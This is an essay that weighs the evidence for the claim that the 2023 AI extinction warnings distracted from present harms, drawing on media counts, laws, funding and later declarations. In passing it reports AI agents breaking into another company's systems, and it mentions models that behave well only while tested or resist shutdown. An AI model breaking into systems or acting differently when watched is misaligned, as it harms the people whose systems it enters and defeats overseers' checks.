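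The team also charted internet searches for "AI extinction", which stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and an international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers were reporting on suicides linked to chatbots. Harm to identifiable young people apparently led people to search for regulation after more than two years of extinction warnings had not.

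These findings make it unlikely that talk of extinction drew public attention away from other harms. They also suggest a complaint that critics of the two texts seldom made. If campaigners want the public to demand regulation, and extinction is the least persuasive reason they can give, they might have achieved more by talking about something else.

### What did newspapers cover?

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that talk of existential risk is risky because it makes such good headlines, which divert attention from immediate threats and from the question of who benefits from AI. They compare the alarm to a Buddhist tale in which a hare hears a fruit fall, thinks the world is ending and starts a stampede. They do not measure whether attention was diverted. They propose a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns.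 This is very close to what CAIS had asked for, and CAIS also used the word "alongside".

One can compare their claim about headlines with counts of what journalists wrote. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected English-language news about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and found 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the effects into categories, and an article could fall into several.

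| Kind of risk | Share of the articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 per cent of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Extinction therefore did not dominate the news about AI's dangers in those years, at least in the outlets sampled. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often (9.1 per cent) than left-leaning ones (6.8 per cent).

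Critics could still point out that extinction received almost four times as much coverage as environmental damage, which *Stochastic Parrots* had discussed first. The table also omits the concentration of power, another of the critics' main concerns, because GPT-4o could not recognise it reliably enough. In a check against human judgements, GPT-4o put about 15 per cent of the effects in a plainly wrong category, so small differences between rows mean little.

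Counting articles also does not measure their prominence, so a front-page story about the end of humanity counts the same as a short item about a faulty benefits system. Allaham and colleagues report the whole period together, so their figures cannot show whether coverage of discrimination fell after the spring of 2023.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares media coverage before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It reports that the share of language evoking danger rose by about a quarter, from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent. The words counted as signs of danger include "risk", "harm" and "safe", so reports on biased software would add to the total, as would reports on extinction. The paper also found more references to "AI risks" that did not specify any risk. That gives some support to critics who feared that vague alarm would replace concrete reporting,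 but ChatGPT could have caused this increase even without the FLI letter or the CAIS statement.

If journalists neglected present harms, uncritical coverage of companies is a more likely cause than warnings about extinction. In the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen (2024) reviewed research on AI journalism. In a 2018 study of British media, nearly 60 per cent of articles about AI centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen acknowledges "plenty of sensationalist coverage" of killer robots and existential risk, but he thinks the larger problem is that reporters take companies' claims at face value. They were doing so several years before the letter and the statement, and articles about new products also take up space that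 could go to present harms.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the New York Times, De Volkskrant and Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found their coverage more critical and nuanced than earlier work had assumed.

The evidence contradicts the claim that warnings about extinction pushed present harms out of the news. The weaker claim, that journalists would have covered present harms more if FLI and CAIS had not published the letter and the statement, remains untested. A researcher could test it by comparing newspapers that covered the two texts heavily with similar ones that hardly mentioned them.

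### Three roundtables out of four

The best evidence for distraction comes from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables about risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. Attention really was limited at the summit, because a minister could attend only one roundtable at a time.

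More than a hundred civil society organisations and experts called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that it left out the people AI affects most. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) also mention complaints from industry in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wanted attention on current problems rather than speculative predictions, and Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, contrasted doomsday scenarios with immediate, tangible risks.

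Like Sam Altman, Clegg and Gomez had products to sell, and a company may find rules about labelling images easier to accept than limits on what it can build. Their agreement therefore adds little to the civil society groups' case.

The organisers had said in advance that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or job losses, and that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to dealing with them. Grunewald found this reasonable, since an environmental summit may focus on the climate and leave litter to local councils. He still counted the agenda as some evidence that warnings about extinction were crowding out attention to present harms.

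It is hard to tell how much attention the summit took away from present harms. Without the alarm about extreme risks, the government would probably not have held a summit on AI safety, and there would have been no roundtables on fairness, whereas a quarter of the summit's roundtables covered it. The agenda shows what the organisers thought most suitable for an international meeting. It is evidence of distraction only if the officials and ministers would otherwise have spent that time on present harms.

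### Did lawmakers neglect present harms?

Bender and Hanna cited the voluntary promises that AI companies made to the White House in the summer of 2023 as their example of misdirected policy. They reasonably called the promises toothless, since nobody could enforce them. But the companies also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content and to study bias and threats to privacy, so the promises were not only about distant dangers.

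The laws and orders that followed give a better picture. The table lists some of the main ones.

| Measure | Present harms | Severe future risks |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's order (2023) | Bias, fraud, deception, privacy, job losses | Reports on the largest training runs |
| European Union's AI Act (2024) | Bans on practices such as social scoring; rules for AI in hiring and credit | Extra duties for the most powerful models |
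| Colorado's AI law (2024) | Discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending | None |
| California's 2024 session | Several laws on deepfakes and other fake content | SB 1047, which the governor vetoed |
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | Intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes | None |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Little | Public safety plans and incident reports for the most advanced models |

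Lawmakers did not abandon present harms. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophes, the opposite of what one would expect if warnings about extinction had distracted from present harms. The American government's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026 may be a counterexample, although export controls alone do not show that anyone feared extinction.

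*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and warned against letting them divert policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The article adds that this list also overlooks people in the global South, because neither talk of doomsday nor the usual talk of immediate harm captures what AI may do there.

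Swoboda and colleagues use some of the same examples. They break the distraction claim into premises, including that talk of extinction lets technology executives dominate policy debates and that it leads politicians to legislate for the future. They find the claim "largely unsupported". Risto Uuk, a co-author, worked for FLI, so their examples should be checked with care. The examples hold up, but there are few of them, and the paper relies on Grunewald for much of the rest, so it should not count as a second, independent investigation.

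They also concede some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning a model's training data of bias and toxic language might do a lot to reduce present harms but nothing to prevent a loss of control. A regulator with ten inspectors would have to decide how many to assign to checking training data.

A list of laws can't show what lawmakers would have done otherwise, and critics could point to bills that failed. California's legislature did not pass AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by automated decision systems, in the same session in which it argued over SB 1047. Either distraction or ordinary lobbying could explain that failure, and the timing alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

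Narayanan, who had co-written two of the best-known essays against the 2023 texts, changed his mind. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* records that when Hoes and Gilardi's article came out, he announced that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He distinguished the individual opinions that the article tested from the coalitions that try to influence policy, but he thought the fear about coalitions had not come true either. Since Biden's order, he had seen many cases in which campaigners for safety and for ethics benefited from each other's work, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate. Both groups lost ground when President Trump revoked the entire order in January 2025.

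The LessWrong post makes the reverse accusation, blaming concern about AI ethics for "poisoning the well". It argues that by 2025 American officials had come to dislike the word "safety" so much that people worried about extinction struggled to get a hearing. Like the claim that extinction warnings distracted from present harms, this one rests on impressions.

The legislative record contradicts the claim that politicians turned away from present harms. The Bletchley summit supports a much narrower claim about that meeting's agenda. No one has tested whether the warnings stopped any particular law from passing.

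### Who got the money?

Grunewald looked up grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of work on present harms. In 2021, Ford gave DAIR $1 million over three years. In August 2023, it gave DAIR another $1.1 million over two years, which raised its annual support from about $330,000 to $550,000. Over the same period, Ford's annual support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 to more than $440,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced over $200 million for work on present harms but gave no timetable.

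These figures rule out only a sudden collapse in funding. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of the decisions may have been under way before the warnings. Grunewald's sample covers two foundations and three recipients, and well-known critics may have found it easier to raise money than lesser-known groups. He accepted that slower and milder damage was still possible.

Critics also feared that talk of extinction would attract money to AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues quote figures showing that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. They think ChatGPT explains this growth better than talk of extinction does, since it made people both want to invest in AI and worry about it. The sum is over a hundred times what the ten philanthropies promised. Anyone trying to recruit a computer scientist to audit hiring software was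 probably competing more with the industry's salaries than with charities that worry about extinction.

Some donors do move money between causes on principle. Jecker and colleagues report that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that his view supports moving resources from present concerns such as global poverty to preventing existential catastrophes. That does divert resources from relieving present suffering. But West, Bender and Hanna were worried about the study of biased algorithms, and a donor who stops buying mosquito nets to fund AI safety takes nothing from it.

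A more troubling case involves public money. In April 2023, the British government committed £100 million to a taskforce that later became its AI Safety Institute. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute did take on other present harms, including fraud and child abuse images. The government presented the change as a turn towards national security, so the warnings of 2023 are not an obvious cause.

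Nobody seems to have counted how many of the researchers who moved to work on extinction had been studying present harms. The move takes someone away from present harms if they had been auditing police software, for example, but not if they had been working on speech recognition. Finding out how common each case was would require the career histories of a few hundred people. One commenter on the LessWrong post had the opposite fear, that work on short-term problems draws funding and talent away from preventing extinction, but had no more evidence than the critics did.

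## What did the other counter-statements ask for?

Several other groups published collective statements in 2023 after the *Stochastic Parrots* authors published theirs. Among the best known, only a letter from BCS, the British professional body for computing, denied outright that AI threatened humanity's existence. Most of the others were about harms AI was already causing, and one group wanted governments to deal with those harms and more distant dangers together. In 2026, some of the people and organisations that had objected to talk of extinction backed a declaration published by FLI.

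### A flat denial from BCS

BCS began collecting signatures on 7 June 2023, eight days after CAIS published the extinction statement, and released its three-sentence letter on 18 July. BCS's *The future of AI* counts 1,374 signatures by 14 July, including those of Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Oxford, and Alan Bundy, a professor of automated reasoning at Edinburgh. The signatories wrote that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and will be a force for good if people make the right decisions about developing and using it. They thought Britain could help lead the way in setting professional and technical standards for AI jobs, supported by a code of conduct, international collaboration and properly funded regulation.

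This is an objection to the text of the extinction statement, because it denies there is a risk to reduce. But BCS offered no more argument than CAIS had, so anyone who complained that CAIS relied on famous names should make the same complaint about BCS. The letter also makes a good outcome depend on good decisions, yet rules out the worst outcome whatever people decide. Perhaps the signatories thought bad decisions would lead to something short of extinction, but they did not explain why.

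Rashik Parmar, the chief executive, sounded less certain when he announced the letter. According to BCS, he expected AI to become a "trusted co-pilot" and not the Terminator, and said that one way of achieving this was for "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage it, which suggests that a safe outcome isn't guaranteed. BCS awards professional qualifications in computing, so it might gain from a licensing rule. That doesn't make Parmar wrong, but anyone who discounts an AI company's warnings because of its interests has the same reason to be careful with BCS's reassurance.

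BCS had a separate objection to the pause letter. Its technical advisers argued in the paper *Helping AI grow up – without pressing pause* that some countries and organisations would ignore a halt to AI development, which would give bad actors an advantage. FLI had asked for a narrower pause, but the objection applies to that too. The BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* blurred the two disputes by saying that the pause letter had suggested superintelligent AI posed an "existential risk". FLI did not use that phrase in the body of its letter, and the claim that BCS contradicted came mainly from CAIS.

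### Whose existence is at risk?

Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023) objected to the way people used the word "existential". It is dated 8 May, three weeks before the extinction statement. Its signatories were sixteen women and non-binary people who worked on technology and human rights, including Timnit Gebru and Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*. They were responding to Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. When CNN asked him about earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru, he said that her concerns were not as "existential" as his.

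The sixteen rejected the idea that "only wealthy white men" get to decide what counts as an existential threat. They applied the term to refugees losing the right to asylum because of racism in border systems, and to people losing access to financial services because of biased software. They asked journalists and policymakers to consult a wider range of experts and seek guidance from the communities that technology harms most.

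A refugee wrongly sent home by a border system may be killed, so the word is reasonable. But the signatories use it for threats to particular people and communities, whereas Hinton meant a threat to all of humanity. Evidence of the first kind of threat neither supports nor undermines claims about the second. The signatories came closest to denying Hinton's claim when they contrasted a "real and present danger" with "science fiction", but they gave no reason to think he was wrong. Their request that journalists consult more people is fair whatever the risk of extinction.

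Data & Society, a research institute in New York, had replied to the pause letter on 3 April with *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023). The reply rejected more industry self-regulation and asked the government for rules that would immediately protect people's rights. It suggested starting with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House had published in October 2022. FLI had also asked for new regulators and liability, so the two organisations agreed on more than the reply suggests. But FLI wanted laboratories to pause voluntarily first and to help write their own safety protocols, and Data & Society had good reason to object to that.

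The largest coalition of organisations wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on 30 October 2023, two days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) reports that more than 100 civil society organisations supported the letter. Connected by Data coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents British unions, and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights. The coalition complained that the summit was closed and that a few corporations were trying to shape the rules, while the workers and communities most affected by AI had little say.

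In a passage quoted by UNI Global Union, the letter criticised "speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems". "Remote" probably meant far off rather than unlikely, because the letter went on to contrast these risks with harms "felt in the here and now". If so, the letter made much the same objection as Lazar and colleagues, that extinction was not urgent. Kate Bell of the TUC said that AI was already affecting how employers hire and fire people, but that working people did not yet have "a seat at the table".

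### A paragraph that almost anyone could sign

Members of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), an academic meeting about the social effects of computing, published their Statement on AI Harms and Policy in June 2023. VentureBeat reported over 150 signatories at first, and the list later passed 250. The signatories included former White House advisers Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, as well as Gebru, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and several Google DeepMind researchers. Seth Lazar, who had disputed the extinction statement, signed as a member of the conference's executive committee.

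The signatories of the statement published by FAccT began by welcoming "the growing calls" for AI that protects the public interest and fundamental rights. Their examples of harm included inaccurate or biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare. They said research already shows how to "design, audit, or resist" AI systems, and they asked policymakers to make full use of these tools. They did not name a law or say which tools they meant.

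FAccT's statement does not mention extinction or a pause, so it addresses a different subject without contradicting the two earlier texts. Its phrase "we already have tools" does not establish that the new safety protocols FLI wanted were unnecessary. An audit that finds racial bias in a hospital's software may not detect a model that behaves well only while people are testing it, and the signatories did not claim that it would.

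People could sign the FAccT statement without dismissing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of one at 99.9 per cent, signed it, as did Gebru. Other signatories included Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and Alan Chan, who had helped as a volunteer to draft the extinction statement and collect signatures, as he and Jan Brauner explained in TIME. Reporters who presented the FAccT statement as the opposing side's answer therefore overlooked some of its signatories. But because Gebru and Yampolskiy could both sign it, a legislator can learn little from the statement about what either of them wants.

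### Adding distant dangers to the list

The AI Policy and Governance Working Group more explicitly included both kinds of danger. Its page at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton lists 37 members, who take part in a personal capacity. They include Dan Hendrycks of CAIS and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, as well as people known for studying present harms, such as Deborah Raji and Rumman Chowdhury. The list is undated, so some may have joined after the group adopted its position. Nine members also signed FAccT's statement.

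The Institute for Advanced Study's AI Policy and Governance Working Group calls for prompt action on both the damage AI does today and "neglected risks on the horizon". It describes a continuum of concerns from bias and insecure jobs to "catastrophic outcomes". The group thus adds other dangers to the one CAIS named in the extinction statement. It also contradicts Lazar and colleagues on urgency, at least if its "catastrophic outcomes" include extinction.

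The group made more specific recommendations than FAccT's signatories did. On 12 June 2023, it advised a US government agency on how to evaluate AI systems and how to give outsiders access to them. In September it sent recommendations on global governance to the United Nations. Checking a model for bias or dangerous abilities requires evaluation and outside access, so these are useful to people who disagree about which danger matters most.

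People can agree that two problems are urgent and still disagree about how to divide attention between them. Janet Haven, a member of the group who worked at Data & Society, told the US Senate that December that a doomsday situation "is, to be sure, a risk". But she wanted policy to focus on problems already affecting Americans, and argued there was no real-world evidence that the existential threat deserved lawmakers' "undivided attention". CAIS had asked for extinction risk to be a priority "alongside" others, so she was objecting to a request it had not made.

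Haven's better point about the comparison with nuclear war was that lawmakers dealing with nuclear weapons had clear evidence of what those weapons do to people and societies, while no comparable evidence existed for AI. That is a good reason to be less confident about the danger, but not a reason to wait for similar evidence of extinction, because nobody would be left to act on it.

### What FLI and the unions agreed on

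In January 2026, a coalition that FLI helped assemble met in New Orleans to agree on principles for AI, which it published on 4 March. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, names Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious and conservative groups among the organisations behind the coalition. Individual supporters ranged from the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed both 2023 texts.

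*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) listed 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories, though some names appear more than once. Two of its supporters are better evidence than the totals of whether the camps had moved. Meredith Whittaker, who had opposed the 2023 warnings, endorsed the declaration. So did the Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Ekklesia lists the AFL-CIO among the signatories of the 2023 letter to Sunak, which dismissed existential risks as remote.

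The declaration has 33 principles. One repeats FLI's 2025 demand for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. Others would require off-switches in powerful systems and forbid designs that let AI improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. These principles come from the AI safety side of the argument.

Many of the remaining principles answer complaints that critics made in 2023. In the pause letter, FLI had asked for liability without specifying who should be liable, and the declaration names developers and deployers. It also calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children. Companies would have to label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and describe their systems' abilities and limitations honestly. The honesty requirement is in effect a rule against hype, which critics had accused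 FLI of spreading.

But the declaration does not cover everything the two camps cared about. Its principles do not contain the words "extinction" or "discrimination", and they do not mention bias, environmental damage or the low-paid workers who filter data. They give much more space to children, families and jobs. Jobs and children were the themes that did best in Trippenbach and colleagues' survey, and Trippenbach signed the declaration. FLI's reasons for the emphasis are not public, but in February it began an advertising campaign, with a budget of up to $8 million, under the similar slogan "Protect What's Human".

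More surprisingly, the preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that advocates altering or replacing humanity. The version that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) links to Sam Altman's essay *The Merge*. Gebru and Émile Torres had grouped longtermism, which they attributed to FLI, with transhumanism. FLI was now making a similar accusation against people in the AI industry.

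Only FLI signed that preamble. The signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so signing does not prove that Whittaker, for example, supports prohibiting superintelligence. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute published a supplementary statement that endorsed the spirit and the five broad themes, then asked for stronger labour rights, protection of copyright and a say for workers in AI research. It also warned against treating AI adoption as inevitable and asked people to recognise the technology's limitations, but it did not mention superintelligence.

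A poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with the declaration, found that 72 per cent wanted AI companies to be legally responsible for harm and 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. But it is easy to agree that something dangerous should wait until it is safe, and the published results don't show what voters would give up for a prohibition. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a public petition for the same principles, made extinction more prominent by stating that AI should enrich humanity, "not wipe us out".

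### Distrusting the messenger

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, issued a statement on 14 September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies had called for slower development. Unlike most of the 2023 counter-statements, it represented a single organisation. In *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, wrote that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should take seriously their warning that the technology is dangerous.

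These positions are compatible, but anyone who distrusts everything the executives say needs another reason to believe in the danger. Greer did not give one, though some were available, such as the break-in by OpenAI agents to another company's systems in July.

Greer also used "existential" in both of the senses that had divided Hinton and his critics. She wrote that unregulated AI was an existential threat "to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself". The causes she mentioned included both people who use AI to kill each other and swarms of AI agents. Naming both avoids the ambiguity that Lazar and colleagues had found in the words "from AI".

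Her demands overlap with the declaration's on corporate accountability, but the texts differ on other subjects.

| Subject | 2023 counter-statements | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Fight for the Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Legally binding rules in place of self-regulation (Data & Society) | Liability for developers and deployers; independent oversight | Strict regulation; companies answer for harm already done |
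| Who has a say | Affected communities (Free Press); workers (letter to Sunak) | The public, through democratic decisions | Independent experts, civil society and affected communities |
| Discrimination | Named by FAccT and Free Press | Not named | Not named |
| Superintelligence | Not named | Prohibited until safe and publicly supported | Not named |
| Open models | Not named | Not named | Regulation should not undermine them |

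The last row could cause disagreement. A developer cannot recall an open model once others have copied it. The declaration would require powerful systems to have an off-switch for their operators, but this helps little if the operator is misusing the system. Supporters of FLI's principles may therefore want to restrict the most capable open models, while Greer feared that such rules would entrench the largest companies.

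### An alliance on demands

By late 2026, parts of the two camps were working together to oppose self-regulation and make companies liable, though they still disagreed about how likely extinction is. Public Citizen, which did not trust the industry, endorsed the declaration in March, accused AI companies of hypocrisy in August, as Common Dreams reported, and asked a court in November to stop them from developing more advanced models.

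Gebru differed from this alliance more in her diagnosis than in her demands. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an interview on 1 October after she won a Right Livelihood Award, she called claims of existential risk overblown and said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". She accused AI companies' leaders of lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. The declaration also opposes regulatory capture and demands liability, so she and FLI could support the same bill while disagreeing about why it was needed.

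The AI Now Institute's *Press* page similarly described its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, as separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" when she spoke to WIRED in November. She pointed to the established field of risk assessment, which has its own rigorous methods. That standard is more demanding than any the 2023 counter-statements proposed. People who warn of extinction could accept it too, provided the assessors also examine systems that companies have not yet released.
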